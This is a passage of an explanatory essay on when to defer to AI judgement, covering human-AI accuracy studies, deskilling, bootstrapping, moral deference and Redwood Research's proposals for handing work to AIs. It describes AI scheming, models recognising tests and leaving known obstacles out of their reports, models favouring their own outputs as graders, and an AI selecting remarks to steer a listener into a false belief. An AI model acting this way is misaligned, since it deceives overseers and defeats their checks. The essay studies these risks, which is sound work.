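People often combine their own judgement with an AI's badly. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better for creating content. Combinations tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

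The doctor who overrides half the disagreements fits this pattern, since 82.5% is better than the doctor alone and worse than the AI alone. But an average over many experiments cannot show that people were overriding the AI in this way. People who know a subject better than the AI may also be able to tell when it is wrong.

In a somewhat more encouraging 2025 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage a set of written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual resources. But they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors added anything to the AI's performance.

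Members of the public did much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a group who used whatever they would normally use at home. This was partly because people left out details the models needed. Deferring to the models could not have fixed this, because an AI's accuracy on complete descriptions does not show how accurate it will be on incomplete ones.

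The models in these studies were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures are probably out of date. But careless overriding would reduce accuracy more with a better AI. If the AI were right 99% of the time, overriding it in half the disagreements would reduce accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points if it were right 95% of the time.

The good results of the Swedish mammography trial suggest that it may help to decide in advance how to divide the work between people and an AI. But no group in the trial relied on the AI alone, so we can't tell whether the combination did better than the AI would have done alone.

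### Does deference erode the skill to notice mistakes?

Lange worries that specialists who always defer will lose the ability to recognise when an AI is wrong. That loss would weaken Lange's safeguards, because a doctor needs medical skill to see that a case is unusual or that the AI has overlooked something.

There is some evidence that such skills can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so other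 changes, such as a different mix of patients, may have contributed to the fall.

A randomized experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students provides stronger evidence about learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), some students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. They scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. Other students used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, which largely prevented the harm. The study is about students acquiring a skill, so it does not show that experts lose one they already have.

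Lange argues that the total-evidence view reduces the risk because it keeps people involved. The Turkish results give this some support, since students who had to work out the answers learned more than those who could ask for them. But a doctor can believe in weighing all the evidence and still get out of practice by always reading the AI's answer first. Jäger's point about understanding also applies. Good teachers want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, and a doctor who only replaces a diagnosis with the AI's will not find out why the first one was mistaken.

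If the doctor in the earlier calculation lost skill and their accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, they would disagree with 30 of the AI's 50 mistakes instead of 35, and with 380 of its correct answers instead of 285. The hospital would need 410 tests instead of 320 and would find fewer mistakes. At 50%, the doctor would be guessing, and their disagreement would be no evidence that the AI was wrong.

A hospital can guard against this without letting doctors overrule the AI whenever they like. It could have doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, which gives them practice and keeps their opinions independent. It could also set aside some cases for doctors to diagnose without AI and track their accuracy over time. This takes time, and doctors may make more mistakes on the cases they diagnose alone, so the hospital would do better to use old cases with known answers where it can.

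## What if no one can score the answers, or the standard itself is disputed?

A hospital can test an AI on old cases with known answers, but the government with the ceasefire offer has no such cases. The same is true for anyone who asks an AI whether people have free will, or what a country should do now to be safe in 200 years. Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years without agreeing on a test. Events may test the 200-year plan, but too late for whoever must decide whether to adopt it. Judging whether another AI can be trusted with power is similar, because the only complete test would be to give it the power.

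### A fuel gauge that vouches for itself

A source's own outputs are not good evidence that it is reliable, even when no independent test exists. Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) with a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no evidence that it works. When she sees that it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge has been right every time and infers that it is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way.

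Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Vogel used it as an objection to reliabilism. If the gauge works, a reliabilist seems forced to say that Roxanne knows each time that the tank is full. Each later step looks like ordinary good reasoning, yet she has plainly learned nothing about the gauge.

Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that other theories face the same difficulty if they let people learn from a source before knowing it is reliable. In his example, a boy wants a red table and asks his father whether the one in front of them might be a white table under a red light. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under a red light, which is much too easy a way to rule out that possibility. But if people must first know that a source is reliable, they have to learn this from a second source, which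 they must already know is reliable too.

In 1986, William Alston discussed the general problem of having to rely on a source to show that the same source is reliable, which he called epistemic circularity. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, sums it up as "nothing can be reliably known without first knowing something reliably". Alston thought it affected even the senses, since all our evidence that our eyes work comes through our eyes or other senses. He concluded that a circular argument can still justify belief in a source that is in fact reliable. But it cannot help someone decide which sources to rely on, because a crystal-ball gazer could argue the same way.

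The odds formula shows why Roxanne's check gives her no evidence about whether the gauge works. Suppose she starts 90% sure that it does. A working gauge passes her check every time, and so does a gauge stuck on "full". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and after a thousand checks she should still be 90% sure.

She could instead drive 300 miles without refuelling and look again. A working gauge would show less fuel, while a stuck one would still read "full". This check also involves reading the gauge, but a faulty gauge could fail it. Alston made a similar point about the senses, which lead us to make predictions that later experience could contradict.

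### An AI that marks its own work

Suppose an AI gives a government 300 pieces of strategic advice and then grades them itself. If it marks as correct every piece it still agrees with, it may score 300 out of 300 even if its judgement is terrible. The 1% bound on the error rate after 300 correct answers does not apply, because nobody scored the answers independently.

Language models have tended to favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models such as GPT-4 scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Those models are now old, but newer ones would also be wrong to approve everything they produce. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch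 expects of its employees.

People could detect the models' favouritism because they could judge the summaries themselves. If the task had been to write a theory of justice, and the models had preferred an AI's theory while the human judges preferred a person's, nobody could have shown which group was favouring its own.

An AI's approval of its own answers can even be a bad sign. Suppose good advisers are self-critical and approve 80% of their own answers on a second look, while poor ones approve 95%. The likelihood ratio of approval is then 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, so each approval is slight evidence that the adviser is poor.

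The government could use a second AI to judge whether the first is trustworthy, but it would then need a reason to rely on the second. Researchers can provide some of the evidence by training models to have known faults, such as a secret the models deny having, and counting how many the second AI detects. This gives the second AI a track record, but only on the kinds of fault that people thought to plant.

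### Standards that rest on nothing further

Roxanne and her mechanic agree about what would make the gauge right, but an evaluator and an AI that don't share standards may disagree about what would make an answer right.

Ludwig Wittgenstein considered this possibility in *On Certainty*, a collection of his late notes published posthumously in 1969. He observed that people can doubt some things only by taking others for granted. A historian who questions the date of a battle does not question whether the earth existed then. Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to the hinges that must stay in place for a door to turn. Ordinary evidence cannot establish these assumptions, because people rely on them to decide what counts as evidence.

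He then imagined people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. If we call them wrong, he asked, aren't we just using our own practice as a base from which to attack theirs? He said we could give them reasons, but the reasons would eventually run out. After that comes persuasion, as when missionaries convert people.

Robert Fogelin applied this to public controversies in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). Two accountants who disagree about a total can add up the figures again, because they agree on the method. In a deep disagreement, such as one over the moral status of a fetus, the two sides may know the same biology and reason equally carefully, but they share no procedure for settling the question. Fogelin concluded that argument cannot resolve such disagreements. Richard Feldman replied in 2005 that both sides can still respond rationally by suspending judgement,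 but doing so would not settle whether the government should accept the ceasefire offer.

### Boghossian's case against relativism

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian argues against the relativist view that when neither side can offer further reasons, each is right by its own standards and there is nothing more to say. He discusses Cardinal Bellarmine, who opposed Galileo's astronomy on the authority of Scripture. A relativist would say that each man's beliefs were justified by his own standards, and that neither set of standards is more correct.

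One of Boghossian's replies is that a standard is a general claim about what justifies what. If all such claims are untrue, as the relativist seems to think, it is hard to see why anyone should follow one. Boghossian also doubts that Bellarmine's standards were so different. Bellarmine trusted his eyes when he read the Bible or looked to see whether it was raining, so he needed to explain why observation should count for less when he looked at the planets.

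This second reply suggests that when an AI seems to follow a standard the evaluator doesn't share, the evaluator can look for a more basic standard they do share and check whether the AI applies it consistently. An AI that ignores a one-in-five-hundred chance of disaster when it recommends a flight, but treats such a chance as decisive when it advises on a war, would need to justify the difference.

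Boghossian allows people to use their own standard without first proving it, as long as they have no legitimate reason to doubt it, but his argument does not establish whose standard is correct. He accepts that meeting a community with different standards and far more advanced science and technology could give them such a reason. A highly successful AI might one day do the same. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not, because it succeeded under rules of logic that mathematicians already accepted.

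### Does visible success carry over?

Suppose an AI follows a foreign standard and does very well wherever people can check its answers. Three possibilities, with invented starting probabilities, show how far this supports the rest.

| The AI's standard is | Before any checks | After many successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on all questions | 20% | 40% |
| Reliable only on questions people can check | 30% | 60% |
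| Unreliable on all questions | 50% | Almost 0% |

The successes rule out the last possibility, which doubles the probability of the first. But they cannot raise it above 40%, because the first two possibilities predict the same successes. This is Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue" again. The evaluator can choose between the first two possibilities only by considering how the AI acquired its standard.

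Many of the skills that help with checkable questions, such as noticing an unstated assumption, also help with philosophy. But training that rewards answers people approve of will teach an AI to be right where people can recognize a correct answer, and elsewhere it may teach the AI only to sound right.

Some questions also become checkable later. An AI could record its opinion of a mathematical conjecture or a political strategy years before anyone can test it. If its early opinions held up, that would favour the first possibility over the second, provided the AI had no reason to expect a test. But questions that eventually get an answer may differ from those that never do.

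The government's AI adviser, which multiplies the badness of each outcome by its probability, shows how the step can fail. An insurance company could see this method succeed across 100,000 policies, because the unusual losses would average out. But the ceasefire decision happens only once, and insurance profits, however large, would not settle the minister's disagreement with the AI about how much a remote chance of a larger war should count. The profits would still be evidence that the AI estimates probabilities well, so the minister could accept its estimate of one in five hundred but reject the way it weighs that chance.

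When assumptions cannot be tested, Worley proposes choosing those that would do the least damage if false. He thinks wrongly concluding that a powerful AI is safe would be far worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one. For the same reason, he advises developers to make no assumption about whether moral facts exist. An AI built to expect moral facts might adopt arbitrary rules in their place, while one that leaves the question open could still change its approach if it learned more.

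This is reasonable when one kind of mistake is clearly worse. The government's position is harder because people may die whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects the AI's advice. To decide which mistake is worse, the minister would have to use one of the disputed standards.

### Proposals to defer anyway

Some AI safety researchers expect people to rely on AIs for such questions before anyone can check the answers. They fear that AI development will soon move too fast for people to supervise, and that developers will need AIs to manage the danger. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust, which means that people would be in trouble if the AIs were untrustworthy, from handing over decisions. A government might be sure that its AI is honest and obedient and still prefer that humans make decisions about war.

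Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over nearly everything: designing and training the next AIs, handling threats from elsewhere, and choosing the overall strategy. People would keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the earth. Its conditions are roughly as follows:

- The AIs are not scheming, which means secretly working against the people they serve.
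- They really try to do well on work that nobody can check, and accept correction and shutdown.
- They are about as good as the best human experts at strategy, philosophy and safety research, including where feedback is poor.
- They stay this way through the equivalent of years or decades of human work.

The proposal recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. These AIs would not have to be perfect, only good enough to notice some of their own faults and build better successors. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this can happen but unsure how hard it would be to reach that point. It tentatively puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers.

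To find out whether AIs meet the conditions, Redwood Research suggests several kinds of test.

| Test | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Makes progress in a well-understood field, such as string theory, after training on data that omits the known results | Physics calls for fewer value judgements than strategy |
| Work trial | Does smaller pieces of the real work | People may miss its mistakes |
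| Unpublished research | Tries to reproduce or improve on conceptual work that the public has never seen | The human researchers may have been wrong |
| Forecasting | Makes forecasts with ample resources but no training in forecasting | Events settle forecasts but not philosophical questions |
| Honeypot | Gets an easy chance to cheat | It may recognise the test |

The length of the AIs' work is a smaller problem than the difficulty of judging it. If the AIs were going to work for ten months at 50 times human speed, a two-month trial would cover more than eight years of human work, and the full task would be only five times as long. But people might need years to judge the result, and in philosophy, extra effort may not make their verdict much more accurate. If developers trained and tested an AI against such verdicts, it could reproduce human errors.

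Redwood Research's approach is to deliberately limit the people who train an AI and study what happens. For example, developers could train three copies of an AI with graders who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, then have much better graders score all three. If the copies are right about 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, they have learned to imitate their graders. If all three are right about 90% of the time, they have learned something better than their graders' opinions, and the quality of the grading in training hardly affects their accuracy.

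This is the most promising of the tests, because an AI that merely imitates its graders could fail it. It can show that an AI's competence extends somewhat beyond its training. But the better graders must be able to recognise a right answer, so developers would still have to assume that the AI remains competent on questions where nobody can. Redwood Research expects such tests to help developers improve their AIs but not to provide a high level of assurance.

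### Conditions that may not hold

The proposal assumes that developers will have separately solved scheming and the problem of AIs behaving differently when they recognise a test. Recent models make that assumption look optimistic. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Someone who has deferred to the AI depends on its reports to learn of obstacles that a manager able to check the work might discover anyway.

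Developers might still hand over trust to the AIs. In a reply to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the Redwood Research proposal's author says this may be right while there is still a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. That would be a reason to accept the AIs' conclusions as a basis for action, but not to believe them.

Other safety researchers also compare deference with its alternatives, asking whether the AIs are more capable and trustworthy than the people they would replace. Human overseers make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired, and they could not seriously review thousands of pieces of research a day. On this view, developers do not need to know how safe the AIs are in absolute terms. They could test whether the AIs are capable enough by removing a year or two of research from the training data and asking the AIs to rediscover it.

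The trust condition has to hold throughout a long task, and the argument that it does is inductive. If the first AIs are as careful as people, they will check their successors as carefully as people would, and those successors will check the next generation. Each step is small, so each generation only has to judge something slightly beyond what it already understands.

The conclusion follows only if errors do not build up. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on good judgement intact, the chance of 20 generations in a row doing so would be about 82%. The AIs might notice and repair their predecessors' mistakes, which would make the chance much higher. But if they had inherited a mistaken standard, they would use it to inspect their successors and find nothing wrong, as Roxanne did with her gauge.

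Critics object to the first step as well. If people cannot tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, rewarding the arguments they like will teach an AI to produce appealing arguments, whether or not they are sound. Defenders reply that developers can train an AI to change its mind as careful people do when they get new evidence, so that after long reflection it would reach the conclusions those people would have reached. This is a better target than people's present opinions. But people can agree more easily on what counts as a sensible response to an experiment than on what counts as a sensible change of mind about ethics. An AI may also be scrupulously honest and good at familiar tasks but still lack the judgement for a new one.

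Experts on AI risk disagree deeply about what to do, so even expert-level judgement may not be enough. Redwood Research thinks it probably is enough, because experiments could settle some disputes and AIs could pursue several approaches at once. It suggests combining AIs that reason in different ways. One objection is that experts mostly act on their own views rather than combining different ways of reasoning, so AIs modelled on them might do the same. Redwood Research also points out that leaving the work to human researchers would not avoid their disagreements.

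### Persuasion that no one can catch

An AI could also lead people into a philosophical error that neither they nor their own AIs could detect. It could do this through what seemed to be an ordinary conversation about morality, choosing each remark for its effect on the listener, without threatening anyone or misstating a fact.

Suppose a moral doctrine is false. An honest speaker's remarks favour it 40% of the time, but would favour it 60% of the time if it were true. A listener who knows these rates should multiply the odds of the doctrine by 1.5 after each favourable remark and divide them by 1.5 after each unfavourable one. Typically, 8 out of 20 remarks would be favourable, which would lower the listener's confidence in the doctrine from 10% to about 2%.

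Now suppose an AI drafts three honest remarks each time and sends the one that favours the doctrine most. The listener would typically hear 16 favourable remarks and 4 unfavourable ones, and end up about 94% sure of a false doctrine, even though an honest speaker might have made each remark.

One reply is that the listener could have an equally capable AI as a defender. If the first AI can predict which remarks will move the listener, the second can too, and it could warn the listener that the remarks keep pushing the same way. In this example the second AI would have some evidence that the first was not being honest, because even if the doctrine were true, an honest speaker would make 16 or more favourable remarks out of 20 only about 5% of the time.

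That calculation uses the rate at which honest remarks favour a true doctrine, but nobody knows that rate for real moral questions. A long run of good arguments for one side may mean that someone is selecting them, or that the side is right. The defending AI sees only the remarks that arrive, not the discarded drafts. To tell the two cases apart, it might need to know which ways of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, which is an unsolved problem.

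### Deferring about right and wrong

Many philosophers think there would be something wrong with simply adopting an AI's answers about ethics, even if the evaluator knew the AI was reliable. Sarah McGrath called this *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). It seems fine to believe that a restaurant is closed because a friend told you, but much odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told you, when you know all the relevant facts about animals and farming and cannot see what is wrong with it. Deference is "pure" when the friend supplies only the moral verdict. There is no puzzle if the friend tells you how farmers treat pigs and you draw your own conclusion.

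Alison Hills offered an explanation the same year in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*. She accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from someone else's word, but thinks they should aim for moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain it in their own words and work out what to do in similar cases, which someone who has only been told the verdict usually can't do. Hills also thinks that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A minister who accepts a ceasefire because the AI recommended it, rather than because it will save lives, may not be acting for those reasons.

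Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often ask for moral advice and are right to do so. Someone who stands to gain from a decision may know that their judgement is biased and ask a more impartial friend. Following that friend's advice can express a serious concern for doing the right thing.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch emphasised the people a decision affects. Suppose a minister makes the right moral choice 70% of the time, and an adviser would make it 90% of the time. If the minister insists on deciding alone, other people will suffer from about 20 more wrong choices in every hundred. Enoch thinks the minister may regret not understanding the reasons but should still defer, because avoiding harm to others matters more than the minister's moral achievement. This seems right when the stakes are high and the adviser really is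 more reliable.

For an AI, the 90% is hard to establish. McGrath pointed out in later work that people can recognise a good weather forecaster by watching the weather, but have no comparable independent check on someone who claims to be a moral expert. They can compare the expert's verdicts only with their own moral judgements or other people's. An AI that agrees with people on easy cases, such as whether torturing someone for fun is wrong, has shown some basic competence. But when it disagrees with them on hard cases, they can't tell from the disagreement whether it understands more than they do or is mistaken.

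A government can still use an AI's moral advice without deferring to it. If the AI points out that the ceasefire line would leave 40,000 civilians under the control of a militia that has massacred others like them, ministers can check the claim and see for themselves why it matters, which gives them a moral reason they understand. But the AI may have chosen which reasons to mention, so ministers should also ask it, and people who disagree with it, for the strongest reasons on the other side.
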